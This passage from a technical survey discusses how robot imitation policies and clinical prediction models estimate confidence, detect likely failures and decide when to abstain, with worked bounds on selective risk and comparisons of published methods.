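Rewording an instruction can change a policy's confidence even when the meaning stays the same. To reduce this effect, Zollo and Zemel had a language model write 20 versions of each instruction and averaged the policy's confidence over them. The robot still acted on the original wording. For OpenVLA, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.088 to 0.053 on the Spatial suite, from 0.060 to 0.036 on Object and from 0.151 to 0.116 on Goal. ECE fell slightly for NORA and UniVLA and rose from 0.113 to 0.114 for MolmoAct.

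OpenVLA's Brier scores improved by only about 3% to 4%, so most of the benefit was a better average level of confidence. Rewording the instruction also changed the movement the policy proposed, though usually only slightly. All six motion values matched those for the original instruction in only 10% to 43% of comparisons, depending on the suite, so the averaged score includes confidence in movements the robot did not make.

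The other correction treats each dimension of the movement separately. In OpenVLA and MolmoAct, ECE differed between dimensions by a factor of up to two, and no dimension was consistently the worst. Platt scaling, a common correction, passes the score through an S-shaped curve whose two parameters the developer fits to recorded successes and failures. Zollo and Zemel fitted a separate curve for each dimension and averaged the results. The separate curves consistently gave a lower ECE than a single curve, in some cases by almost 20%, over 1,000 random splits that used a fifth of the trials for fitting and the rest for testing.

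Fitting the confidence score to task outcomes shifts it from estimating how well the policy matches the demonstrator toward estimating task success, without changing the robot's actions. However, applying a single increasing function to every score keeps the attempts in the same order, so it cannot fix a score that ranks them badly. All of these results come from simulation, mostly under conditions close to those of training.

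### Pooling similar actions

If the equally good actions are close together, adding up their probabilities solves the two-dose problem. If 10 mg and 12 mg count as neighbors, their combined probability is 0.96 and the policy acts. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to three robot policies in *Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Pre-trained Language-Conditioned Imitation Learning Policies*. For each candidate movement, their method adds the probabilities of all movements within a set distance, then executes the candidate with the largest total.

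On 18 simulated tasks, the policy PerAct succeeded in 38.2% of attempts when it executed the most probable movement. Pooling, which sums probabilities over neighboring movements, raised this to 38.5% on its own and to 41.4% when the researchers first calibrated the probabilities with 25 demonstrations of each task. Calibration matters because rescaling the raw scores can change which neighborhood has the largest sum, even though it doesn't change how individual movements rank. The 3.2-point gain over the baseline is modest evidence of an improvement, since each success rate has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points.

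Another policy, CLIPort, benefited more from pooling when the scene contained small distracting objects. On a block-stacking task, the distractors lowered its average reward from 0.95 to 0.80 without pooling, but only from 0.98 to 0.97 with it. The policy could assign high probability to a single isolated point on a distractor, but pooling favored the larger region of moderately probable points on the right object.

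Wu and colleagues used pooling to choose an action but did not test it as a signal for abstaining. Either use requires someone to decide which actions are interchangeable. Passing an obstacle on the left or on the right may be equally safe even though the movements are far apart, while two movements a centimeter apart may differ in whether they hit a glass. Pooled probability still measures how closely an action matches what the demonstrators did, so an error they made habitually gets a high score.

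### Disagreement between predictions

An ensemble is a set of policies trained on the same demonstrations, with different random starting values or resampled data. The members should learn similar actions where there are many demonstrations and different ones where there are few, so their disagreement should indicate that a situation is unfamiliar.

*DISEIL* (2026) compares several methods that hand control to an expert when such a signal crosses a threshold. EnsembleDAgger combines the variance of an ensemble's predictions with a measure of how far actions differ. DropoutDAgger gets a similar spread from one network by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off. SafeDAgger instead trains a classifier to predict when the policy is about to deviate from the expert, so its signal estimates how well the policy matches the expert.

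Ensemble members do not always disagree when they should. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) studies a training method that penalizes a learner when ensemble disagreement exceeds a threshold, set at a high quantile of the disagreement on the demonstrations. For learners whose actions follow a Beta distribution, which has fixed limits, disagreement often stayed below the threshold, so the penalty rarely applied. An abstention rule with the same ensemble and threshold would also rarely have triggered. Ensemble disagreement also fails to reveal the demonstrators' habitual errors, because every member learns them from the same demonstrations.

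Many newer robot policies generate movements by random sampling, so one policy can produce different plans for the same situation. The spread of these plans is ambiguous, like the split between two doses. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out that variance is a poor measure of uncertainty when several distinct actions are valid. Suppose a policy steers around an obstacle, with half of its samples passing one meter to the left and half one meter to the right. Their variance is 1 m². A policy that spreads its samples evenly across the two meters, including the obstacle, has a variance of only 1/3 m².

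Entropy ranks the two policies correctly because it measures how many different outcomes the samples cover, regardless of how far apart they are. With positions sorted into 16 bins, the policy with two clear options has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69, and the policy whose samples are spread evenly across the bins has an entropy of log 16, or about 2.77. Römer and colleagues sample a batch of plans at each decision, calculate the entropy at each future step of the plans, and sum the entropies.

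A related signal, STAC, compares successive plans. If a robot plans sixteen movements and executes eight before planning again, the old and new plans both cover the next eight. If they differ there, the robot may be failing, but a plan can also change because the policy has just settled on one of several good options. In tests by Römer and colleagues, STAC's balanced accuracy at predicting failure, where chance is 0.50, was 0.88 when a robot pushed a chair but only 0.48 when it sorted blocks, a task with many valid sequences.

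In *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) found STAC similarly weak on a soldering robot. Its AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal moment gets a more suspicious score than a normal one, was 0.54, close to chance (0.5). Checking for consistency also doesn't catch a plan that is consistently wrong. The robot in *FocusVLA* that dropped its object and went on to "place" it could well have had consistent plans.

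### Distance from the training data

Comparing the current situation with those in the training data measures familiarity more directly. Römer and colleagues do this with two neural networks. The first has random parameters that never change, and the second learns to reproduce the first's outputs for situations from successful attempts. The two networks' outputs nearly match in familiar situations and tend to diverge in new ones.

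New situations do not always lead to failure, so FIPER combines this distance score with the entropy of the planned actions and predicts failure only if both are high over a short period. The researchers tested it on three simulated tasks and two real-robot tasks, with changes such as blocks of a different size or a rope in a new starting position. The distance score alone had a balanced accuracy of 0.67, entropy alone 0.74, and the combination 0.78.

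FIPER caught 91% of failures but also raised an alarm in 35% of successful attempts. With the same type of threshold, an alarm on either score caught practically every failure but also occurred in 95% of successful attempts. A 35% false alarm rate might be tolerable if the fallback is a short pause, but it would be a serious burden if each alarm called a clinician to the bedside.

Rolland and colleagues examined harmless novelty more closely with a system called FIDeL, which compares camera images with stored features of normal demonstrations and marks the parts of the image that differ most. A person walking past in the background or stray screws on the workbench would be an anomaly but not a failure, while dropping the soldering iron would be both. The researchers labeled anomalies and failures separately so they could measure the effect of confusing the two.

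On the soldering task, the share of normal moments that the anomaly detector correctly left unflagged fell by 23% when the researchers counted harmless anomalies as normal. FIDeL therefore sends each anomaly to a vision-language model, along with a task description, a reference image from a demonstration, and the marked region. The model classifies the anomaly as harmless or as a threat to the task. With this filter, FIDeL flagged 85.8% of failure moments and left 74.8% of the others unflagged. The filter also dismissed a few real failures, and it is slow to run if the detector triggers often.

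Failures can also occur in familiar situations. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) notes that small errors can add up until a behavior-cloned policy fails, even under the conditions it was trained for. Rolland and colleagues give the example of pressing buttons in the wrong order, where each image looks normal. The habitual error in the oxygen example also fits, because it harms the patients the records describe best.

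### Detectors trained on outcomes

A developer who has records of both successful and failed attempts can train a detector to predict task success directly. *SAFE* (2025) does this with the internal features of vision-language-action models, which are the numbers a network computes between its input and output. The detector turns these features into a single score for the likelihood of failure. The tests used OpenVLA, pi0 and pi0-FAST, in simulation and on real robots, and included tasks that the detector had not been trained on. SAFE had the best balance of accuracy and speed among the methods compared, which suggests that some signs of failure are common to many tasks.

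Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, need failed attempts only for a final calibration step. Their method also works with policies that generate continuous movements and provide no action probabilities. It first estimates how often something like the current state occurred in successful demonstrations:

1. The method assigns a random list of +1s and −1s to every moment in the demonstrations.
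2. A small network learns to predict each list from the policy's internal features and the time since the start.
3. If n moments look alike to the network, its best prediction is the average of their n lists. The random signs partly cancel, so the average squared value of the prediction is about 1/n.

A state that resembles 100 demonstrated moments thus has a score of about 0.01, and one that resembles four has a score of 0.25. Including the time matters because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but suspicious after the object should have been lifted. Platt scaling, fitted to labeled successes and failures, then converts the scores so far into a probability of task success. The method assumes that states closer to successful demonstrations are more likely to lead to success, which is false for the exceptions in the previous section.

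Huang and colleagues compared VLAConf with simpler methods on the policy pi0.5. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt gets lower confidence than a randomly chosen successful one.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same success rate for every attempt | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Linear classifier trained on outcomes | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| DeepSVDD, distance from successful demonstrations | 0.057 | 0.096 | 0.571 |
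| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

The method with the lowest ECE gives every attempt the same confidence, so no threshold can separate failures from successes. VLAConf has the highest ECE of the four methods but is by far the best at ranking successes above failures. A system that must decide when to abstain needs this ranking, while calibration can often be improved afterward.

The researchers also tested whether the score identifies attempts that need help. An expert policy took over briefly when confidence was low. With help in 10% of attempts, success rose from 88.7% to 94.7%, compared with 89.7% when a similar share of attempts received help at random. With help in 30% of attempts, success was 92.0%, lower than the 94.0% reached when the expert stepped in at a fixed time in 27% of attempts. The researchers selected the attempts by ranking complete recordings, so a robot could not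 have followed the same procedure live.

The results on a real robot arm are weaker than the simulation results. In 151 attempts at three tasks, VLAConf had a worse Brier score on each task than a constant forecast of that task's success rate. The difference was small for putting a toy duck in a cooker (0.155 compared with 0.153) and larger for folding a towel (0.271 compared with 0.250). These figures are imprecise, with about 50 attempts per task, but they don't establish that VLAConf can identify failures outside simulation.

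Outcome records can also be used to retrain the policy itself, so that its own action probabilities reflect success. Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, did this with OpenVLA on 500 simulated starting arrangements, of which 100 were for testing. He paired moments from successful and failed attempts at the same task, at about the same fraction of their length. The training loss for a pair is

[max(0, 0.2 − c⁺ + c⁻)]²,

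where c⁺ is the policy's confidence in the successful attempt and c⁻ its confidence in the failed one. The loss is zero once c⁺ exceeds c⁻ by at least 0.2.

Before this training, the policy's raw confidence had an AUROC of 0.4485 for detecting failures, no better than chance. Afterward, the AUROC averaged 0.739 over three training runs. The two figures use different summaries of the seven action probabilities, but the retrained policy still reached 0.733 with the original summary. Average task success fell from 58% to 55%, with 58, 54 and 53 successes in the three runs. Since the same parameters produce both the confidence and the movements, training one can alter the other. Godwin also notes that a failed attempt may contain correct early actions, and this method can teach the policy to be less confident in them. In such cases, task success is a misleading label for whether a single action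 was acceptable.

A much simpler alternative was to leave the policy unchanged and train a linear probe, a weighted sum of its internal features, to predict failure. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.644 on the test attempts. CalVLA's advantage of 0.096 has a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.202, so the study did not establish that retraining is better. On the 50 attempts set aside for choosing settings, the probe scored higher than CalVLA, 0.703 to 0.630. Until a larger test shows which is better, the probe is the more cautious choice because it cannot make the policy's actions worse.

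Outcome training is harder in intensive care than in these experiments. A simulated robot can fail hundreds of times without harming anyone, whereas a hospital can collect failures only when they happen despite its efforts to prevent them. The ECMO records contain at most one final outcome per child, and a poor outcome does not reveal which of the hourly decisions about the child's care, if any, contributed to it.

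## The calibration a threshold needs to limit harm

A score can estimate the right quantity and still be too inaccurate to support a threshold. A designer who sets the threshold at 0.95 expects no more than 5% of executed actions to be wrong. An action is wrong here if it differs from what the score is meant to predict, which for a behavior-cloned policy is the demonstrator's choice. Whether the error rate stays within 5% depends on how large the calibration errors are and which decisions they affect.

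### What a threshold guarantees

Let a(p) be the share of right actions among all those proposed with confidence p, and let the system act whenever p is at least τ. The selective risk is the average of 1 − a(p) over the executed actions. The limit that τ places on it depends on what the designer knows about a(p):

1. If the score is exactly calibrated, a(p) = p. An executed action with confidence p is then wrong with probability 1 − p, which is never more than 1 − τ. Therefore selective risk ≤ 1 − τ.
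2. If the gap between a(p) and p is at most e at every level from τ upward, a(p) is at least p − e. Therefore selective risk ≤ 1 − τ + e.
3. If the designer knows only that the gap averages e over all decisions, which is what the expected calibration error (ECE) measures, the executed actions might account for all of it. Their own average gap could then be as large as e divided by coverage. Therefore selective risk ≤ 1 − τ + e/coverage.

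The table gives the three limits for τ = 0.95 and e = 0.02.

| Coverage | Exact calibration | Gap of at most 0.02 at every level above τ | Average gap (ECE) of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 7% | 7% |
| 50% | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| 10% | 5% | 7% | 25% |
| 2% | 5% | 7% | no limit |

Tightening the third limit requires more information, because all of a policy's calibration errors may be above the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, so the same ECE gives a weaker guarantee about the actions the policy still takes.

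Binning weakens the third guarantee further. With 15 equal bins, the top bin runs from 0.933 to 1, so a threshold of 0.95 falls inside it. Underconfident cases just below the threshold can cancel overconfident ones just above it, leaving the bin's gap close to zero. A designer can avoid this by starting a bin at the threshold and examining the executed actions separately.

### Rare actions behind a low ECE

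Suppose an ECMO policy makes 1,000 decisions and executes those with a confidence of at least 0.95. In 950 of them it proposes "no change" with a confidence of 0.99, and 99% of these proposals are right. In the other 50 it proposes a change with a confidence of 0.95, but only 60% of these are right. The policy therefore executes all 50 changes, and 20 of them are wrong. The ECE is still only 0.0175, because the first group adds nothing to it and the second adds 0.05 × (0.95 − 0.60).

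Nobody would notice the problem from the overall error rate either. About 30 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong, or 3%, which is within the 5% the designer expected. The 20 wrong changes are hard to see in both figures because they are averaged with the 950 easy decisions.

The third bound correctly indicates the risk if coverage counts only changes to the controls. A "no change" output leaves the controls as they are, just as a no-op does, so the policy intervenes in only 5% of hours. The bound is then 0.05 + 0.0175/0.05 = 0.40, which equals the error rate among the changes.

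The remedy is to measure calibration separately for each proposed action, so that when the policy proposes "increase" with 95% confidence, it has to be right in 95% of those hours. *Calibrated Selective Classification* mentions calibration by predicted class as one of several more precise alternatives to its own measure, which pools all classes. A policy with four knobs needs eight such checks on changes, one for each direction of each knob.

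### Overconfidence and underconfidence

ECE counts overconfidence and underconfidence alike, but only overconfidence can push selective risk above its limit. The second bound requires only that a(p) be at least p − e for actions above the threshold. If actions with a stated probability of 0.95 are right 99% of the time, selective risk is lower than the stated probabilities imply. Calibration errors for actions below the threshold do not affect selective risk, because the system does not execute those actions.

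Therefore, only overconfidence above the threshold can break the guarantee. A more useful measure than ECE is the average amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy among executed actions, with underconfident levels counted as zero. If this average is e, selective risk is at most 1 − τ + e, and this bound doesn't require dividing by coverage.

Underconfidence reduces coverage instead. Suppose a policy gives a confidence of 0.90 to proposals that are right 97% of the time. With a threshold of 0.95, it abstains on all of them, and the patients receive the fallback. With the losses used earlier for an unstable patient, 20 for a wrong action and 4 for inaction, acting would have an expected loss of 0.6, compared with 4 for abstaining. The actions the policy does execute are still as safe as the threshold implies, but the unstable patient is worse off. Lowering the threshold to 0.80, which suits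 these losses, would not help if the policy gave the same proposals a confidence of 0.75.

### Calibration within groups

Suppose a policy states a confidence of 95% for 1,000 patients and is right for 950 of them. It is calibrated, with an ECE of zero, and the decisions accepted by a threshold of 0.95 are right 95% of the time, as intended. But suppose also that 900 of the patients have a common form of the illness, and that the policy is right for 99% of them but only 59% of the other 100. The overall accuracy is still 95%, since 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95.

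The 100 patients with the rare form receive 41 of the 50 wrong actions. If a wrong action has a loss of 20, acting on one of these patients has an expected loss of 8.2, while abstaining has a loss of only 1 if the patient is stable. The first bound still holds for the patients as a whole, but its derivation does not cover subsets of them.

Calibration within groups requires a(p) = p separately in each group. The policy's confidence would then have to be 0.99 for the common form and 0.59 for the rare one, and the limit of 1 − τ would hold for both. A designer can check this only for groups that can be identified in the data. Each group also needs enough cases for a meaningful estimate, and 78 children make that difficult.

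Multicalibration extends the requirement to a large collection of overlapping groups, which may depend on the inputs or on a network's internal features. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) define multicalibration error roughly as the largest absolute average for any group. Each average is taken over all cases, and each case contributes the difference between outcome and stated probability, multiplied by a weight that marks membership in the group. In the example, the average for the rare form is 0.1 × (0.59 − 0.95) = −0.036, so the multicalibration error is at least 0.036, although the ordinary ECE is zero.

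### Calibration for decisions

A designer who has fixed the rule for when to act may not need confidence to be calibrated at every level. To predict the number of wrong actions under that rule, the designer only needs the average confidence of the executed actions to equal their accuracy. Calibration for decisions requires similar agreement under every rule the designer might use, with each rule's own losses. If the threshold is 0.95 for stable patients and 0.80 for unstable ones, the losses predicted from confidence must match the actual losses among the executed actions in each group.

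This agreement makes the forecast of total harm correct, but it doesn't ensure that the policy should execute every action above the threshold. Suppose the policy acts on unstable patients when its confidence is at least 0.80. Half of the executed actions have a confidence of 0.80 and are right 70% of the time, and half have a confidence of 0.90 and are always right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the forecast of 15% wrong actions is accurate. But the actions at 0.80 have an expected loss of 6, compared with 4 for the fallback, so the system should have abstained on them. Detecting this problem requires comparing confidence with accuracy for actions close to the threshold.

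### From agreement to harm

All of these bounds limit how often a behavior-cloned policy departs from its demonstrator. To limit harm, the designer must add the cases in which the policy copies an action that hurts the patient. If an executed action does harm, either the demonstrator would have chosen something else or the demonstrator would have chosen the same harmful action. Therefore, among executed actions,

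harm rate ≤ rate of disagreement + rate at which the demonstrator takes the same action and it harms.

If the threshold keeps the policy's disagreement with clinicians below 5% of executed actions, and another 2% are harmful actions that clinicians would also have taken, then less than 7% of executed actions are harmful. The true rate may be much lower because many disagreements are harmless, such as those between two equally good doses.

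The threshold controls only the first term. In the earlier example, where clinicians habitually left the oxygen supply too high, a perfectly calibrated policy disagrees with them in only 3% of such hours, but the second term is 97%. The sum is therefore 100%, which places no limit on harm.

The clinicians' overall record is also weak evidence about that term. Suppose 1% of all their actions are harmful, and the policy acts in 10% of situations. If all the harmful actions occur in those situations, they make up 10% of what the policy executes. This could happen because a high threshold selects situations in which demonstrators behave alike, possibly because they share a mistaken routine. Estimating the second term requires expert review or outcome data for the kinds of actions the system would execute.

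### Choosing the best of many candidates

Calibration can also fail when a system scores several candidate actions and executes the one with the highest score, because this favors candidates whose scores are too high. Suppose a robot generates ten movements, each with an 80% chance of being acceptable. Its scores are right on average, but each is independently 0.15 too high or 0.15 too low with equal probability. At least one movement will almost certainly score 0.95, and the robot will choose it even though its chance of being acceptable is still 80%.

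Calibrating the scores on a large set of candidates can still leave the chosen ones overconfident. Suppose half of the scenes are easy, and all ten candidates in each score 0.95 and are acceptable. In each of the other scenes, only one candidate scores 0.95, and it is acceptable 45% of the time. For every pair of scenes, one of each kind, 11 candidates score 0.95 and an average of 10.45 are acceptable. That is 95%, so the score is perfectly calibrated across candidates. But the robot executes only one 0.95-scoring candidate per scene, and only 72.5% of those are acceptable, because each easy scene contributes ten such candidates to the calibration data but only one executed movement.

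The calibration data must therefore consist of chosen actions, one for each decision. *Calibrated Selective Classification* meets this requirement when it measures multi-class calibration, because it compares the confidence in the top class with how often that class is correct. A developer who later increases the number of candidates from ten to a hundred needs to repeat the measurement, since a larger pool makes it more likely that the chosen action's confidence is an overestimate.

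### What recalibration leaves unchanged

Recalibration usually passes every score through one increasing curve. If actions with a raw score of 0.95 are right 80% of the time and those with 0.99 are right 95% of the time, the curve maps 0.95 to 0.80 and 0.99 to 0.95. A threshold of 0.95 on the new scores then accepts the same actions as a threshold of 0.99 on the old ones. This restores the promised limit on selective risk, but the designer could have done the same by raising the threshold on the raw scores.

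Such a curve keeps the scores in the same order, so it also leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged. The patients with the common and the rare form of the illness all have a score of 0.95, so recalibration gives them all the same new score. Calibration limits the share of executed actions that are wrong, while ranking determines how many actions the system can execute under that limit.

Rabanser and Papernot measure the loss from imperfect ranking by comparing a selective classifier with an ideal one that accepts every correct prediction before any incorrect one. For a classifier with overall accuracy A, the ideal accuracy is 100% up to a coverage of A, and A divided by coverage beyond that. In the earlier example, 670 of 1,000 decisions were right, so A is 67%. The actual accuracy was 20 points below the ideal at 60% coverage (80% against 100%) and 4.4 points below it at 90% coverage (70%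 against 74.4%).

They attribute the gap to five sources, which have the following counterparts in an imitation policy.

| Source of the gap | Example in an imitation policy | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible noise | Demonstrators act differently in situations with the same description | None for a fixed description; repeated labels can show how large it is |
| Limited model | The policy is too simple to reproduce the demonstrators' choices | A larger or better-trained model |
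| Ranking error | Wrong actions score higher than right ones | A score that uses more information about each case |
| Sampling error | Too few test cases to place the threshold | More held-out cases |
| Training problems and distribution shift | Training stopped too early, or the patients have changed | Better training; adaptation to the new situations |

The sources interact, so the scheme can't always assign a share of the gap to each. Using a larger model, for example, may improve both the predictions and their ranking. The gap can be much larger on noisy data. When Rabanser and Papernot tested Gemma 3, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions, the area between the ideal and actual curves was 0.107 overall, 0.018 on the quarter of questions they rated easiest, and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Adjusting a confidence score can't remove the noise in hospital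 records, where clinicians sometimes treat patients with identical descriptions differently.

Better scores do reduce ranking error. One experiment compared four methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, using three networks of different sizes. The baseline was the highest class probability. Temperature scaling, which divides the raw class scores by a constant T before the softmax, consistently lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) but left the gap largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training, reduced the gap slightly. An ensemble of five networks reduced it most.

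Temperature scaling is unusual because it can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence when there are more than two classes. In an example from the paper, one input has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. With T = 1, their highest probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, so the first input ranks higher. With T = 3, they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second does. The first input's top probability falls more because raising T makes both of its moderately plausible alternatives more probable, while the second input's one close competitor is already almost as probable as its top class.

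A pair changes order whenever the temperature at which its two confidences are equal lies between 1 and the fitted value of T. Rabanser and Papernot's argument that such swaps are very rare, because the confidences must be equal at one exact temperature, is therefore too strong. Their experiments are better evidence that the effect is small. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), a comparison of 523 image classifiers, found that temperature scaling improves the ranking of some models, mostly those with a fitted T below 1. Ranking and ECE did not necessarily improve together.

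Some recalibration methods make the ranking of cases by confidence worse. Histogram binning, for example, replaces all the scores in an interval with a single value, so a system that can accept only some of the cases in that interval has to choose among them at random.

### Testing whether a better ranking exists

A developer can test whether a model's confidence score leaves out useful information by training a second model to predict the first one's errors. Rabanser and Papernot did this with a small network that took an image classifier's internal features as input. They trained it on a fifth of the training data, held out from the classifier, and compared its squared error on test images with that of the classifier's own confidence. If the second model predicts errors better, the features contain information about errors that the confidence score doesn't capture.

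In the example with two forms of the illness, the stated confidence of 0.95 has an average squared error of 0.0475. A second model that recognizes the rare form can predict an error rate of 1% for the common form and 41% for the rare one, which lowers the squared error to 0.0331. Error prediction is connected to multicalibration because, whenever a second model predicts errors better than the stated confidence does, there is a calibration failure in some group definable from the same features, even if nobody had thought to check that group.

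On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the second model gained little over any of the four methods. On CIFAR-100, it gained substantially over the single network, with or without temperature scaling, but little over self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On a set of car photographs with 196 classes, it gained little over the ensemble but more over the other three methods. Rabanser and Papernot also derive a limit on ranking error from the size of this gain, but their proof omits a division by coverage, so it doesn't establish the limit at low coverage, where a cautious system operates. The comparison is still a useful diagnostic, though finding no gain may only mean that the second model was too weak or had too little data.

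Another approach trains the original model to be less certain when it is likely to be wrong. Miller, in *Clinical AI that is more honest about what it doesn’t know*, describes one such method, CURA, developed at Washington University in St. Louis. The researchers adapted three language models to predict patients' risks from clinical notes. Before the new training, the models often showed almost no uncertainty. Across five prediction tasks, the researchers report better calibration with no loss in the models' ability to distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients. The account comes from the researchers' own university and gives no figures.

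### Abstaining when the confidence itself is doubtful

A system can also abstain because its confidence is unreliable, whether that confidence is high or low. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Adam Fisch, Tommi Jaakkola and Regina Barzilay call the goal selective calibration, which means that stated probabilities should match outcomes among the cases the system accepts. For example, accepted cases with a stated probability of 30% should turn out positive 30% of the time.

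The motivating example is a model that estimates the risk of lung cancer from a CT scan. If a patient's true risk is 30%, the prediction "no cancer" will probably be correct, but the patient's care may depend on knowing the risk. A system that rejects uncertain predictions would withhold this information, whereas one that rejects unreliable probabilities could provide it.

Fisch and colleagues illustrate the method with two kinds of inputs, one whose stated probabilities are exact and one whose stated probabilities are too low by a fixed amount. A selector that accepts only the first kind gives perfectly calibrated results without changing any probabilities. In practice, the selector is a small neural network that takes the model's confidence and several measures of how unusual the input is. Training penalizes it for accepting cases with similar stated probabilities that are far from the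 actual outcomes. The researchers also altered the training data in many ways so that the selector would learn to recognize unreliable probabilities under conditions it had not seen.

For the lung cancer test, the selector was trained on 6,282 scans from a national screening trial at 33 hospitals, with new conditions simulated by changing the mix of hospitals. It was tested on 1,337 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, whose patients and scan types differed from those in the trial. Across this task and two image benchmarks, the selector reduced calibration error, averaged over coverage levels, by 18% to 25% compared with typical methods such as selection by confidence. Some methods that rejected the most unusual inputs made calibration worse than accepting everything, which agrees with the finding in robotics that unfamiliarity and failure are different.

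Another drawback of selecting by confidence was that it accepted mainly scans with a low predicted risk, because the model's confidence was highest on those. When the system rejected 10% of the scans, a disproportionately large share of the rejected scans came from patients who later developed cancer. The new selector also rejected these patients' scans disproportionately, but less so.

With selective calibration, an imitation policy would need two checks before acting, one for whether its confidence is reliable and one for whether that confidence exceeds τ. The second check is needed because a well-calibrated confidence of 30%, though useful to a radiologist, is a poor reason to execute an action. Even with both checks, a low average calibration error among the cases that pass the first gives only the third bound, in which that error is divided by the share of those cases that also pass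 the second.

The researchers acknowledge that selective calibration also averages over patients. In the example with two forms of the illness, accepting everyone already gives a calibration error of zero. Rejecting the rare form would raise the error to 0.04, because the remaining patients have a stated confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.99. The researchers' training loss compares each probability with the individual outcome, so it might still lead the selector to reject the rare form, but the definition of selective calibration doesn't require this.

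### Evidence from intensive care

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) provides the most direct clinical evidence on low ECE and abstention. The researchers trained classifiers to predict which of 25 conditions, such as septicemia or heart failure, a patient has during an intensive care stay. The data came from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and paired electronic records with chest X-rays. The training set had 7,841 samples and shared no patients with the test set. The researchers compared models that used only records or only X-rays with three that used both (MedFuse, DrFuse and MeTra), and trained each model from five random starting points. Each classifier abstained on its most uncertain predictions.

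The table shows averages over the 25 conditions for MedFuse, the best of the standard models, and for three attempts to improve it. AUROC compares the predicted risks of patients with and without a condition. Selective AUROC summarizes this measure over the accepted cases as the threshold varies. ECE is in percentage points.

| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.08 |
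| With temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 1.97 |
| With extra weight on rare conditions | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.88 |
| With group-aware priors | 0.743 | 0.729 | 8.31 |

Abstention lowered the average AUROC, although it was meant to leave the classifier with the cases it handles well. The effect varied greatly by condition. For heart failure, which 31% of the patients had, AUROC rose from 0.792 on all cases to 0.842 on those the classifier kept (selective AUROC). For acute cerebrovascular disease, which 8% had, it fell from 0.856 to 0.560, close to chance.

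ECE did not reliably predict these results. Temperature scaling lowered it slightly without changing selective AUROC, and the two methods with the highest selective AUROC had the worst ECE. Lechuga López and colleagues describe the gains from extra weighting as small, dependent on the condition and rarely statistically significant. The average gain was 0.059, but results varied widely, so the table is weak evidence that extra weighting helps.

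The researchers attribute the failures to severe miscalibration in patients who have the condition. In this group, MedFuse's calibration error averaged 49.20, compared with 8.86 in patients without it and 2.08 overall. The two group figures do not by themselves show miscalibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model can have a large error when patients with and without the condition are measured separately. Suppose 8.6% of patients have had a heart attack and a model gives everyone a probability of 8.6%. Its calibration error (ECE) across all patients is zero. Among the patients who had a heart attack, the true share is 100%, so the gap is 91.4 points. Among the others, the gap is 8.6 points.

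MedFuse's results for heart attack, which 8.6% of the training patients had, are close to this pattern, with 86.9 for patients with the condition, 8.1 for those without it and 0.8 overall. Much of the "miscalibration" is therefore the model's inability to tell which patients have the condition. The measure also depends on how rare a condition is, which may explain part of its correlation with poor selective AUROC across the 25 conditions.

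The fall in selective AUROC also doesn't necessarily mean that more of the accepted predictions were wrong. For a rare condition, a classifier is most confident about patients with a very low predicted risk. Rejecting uncertain cases removes many of the patients it had correctly rated as higher risk, so nearly all who remain are healthy. The error rate among them can be very low even if the classifier can't identify the few who are ill. Lechuga López and colleagues note that their measures collapse when nearly all the accepted cases belong to one class.

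Like the lung cancer result, the study is better evidence about who receives help than about violations of a limit on selective risk. An ECMO policy with a high threshold could show the same pattern. It would be most confident in the many hours when clinicians leave the settings alone and abstain in many hours when a change is due. Its selective risk could stay below 5% while it gave almost no useful recommendations.

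## Setting a threshold from held-out data

To limit selective risk without trusting the policy's stated probabilities, a designer can run the policy on held-out cases, count the errors above each candidate confidence threshold, and pick a threshold above which errors are rare enough. The confidence score only has to rank the cases, so there is no need to recalibrate it with a single increasing curve, which would leave the ranking unchanged.

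The procedure in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses the score only to rank inputs. If the ranking is poor, the limit on errors still holds, but the procedure finds a threshold only at low coverage, or finds none.

### From strict to lax thresholds

A low error count can be luck. A policy that is wrong 10% of the time has a 12% chance of making no errors in 20 cases. The procedure therefore compares the target with an upper confidence bound instead of the observed error rate. If the policy executed n held-out cases and got k of them wrong, the bound b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ:

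Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. With δ = 0.05, the true error rate exceeds b in at most 5% of possible held-out samples. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use this bound to scan the thresholds:

1. Before looking at the held-out errors, the designer sets a target for selective risk and lists the thresholds from strict to lax.
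2. At the strictest threshold, the designer counts executed cases and errors and computes b.
3. If b is no higher than the target, the threshold passes and the designer moves to the next one.
4. At the first threshold that fails, the designer stops and uses the last one that passed.

The table shows an invented example with a target of 5% and δ = 0.05.

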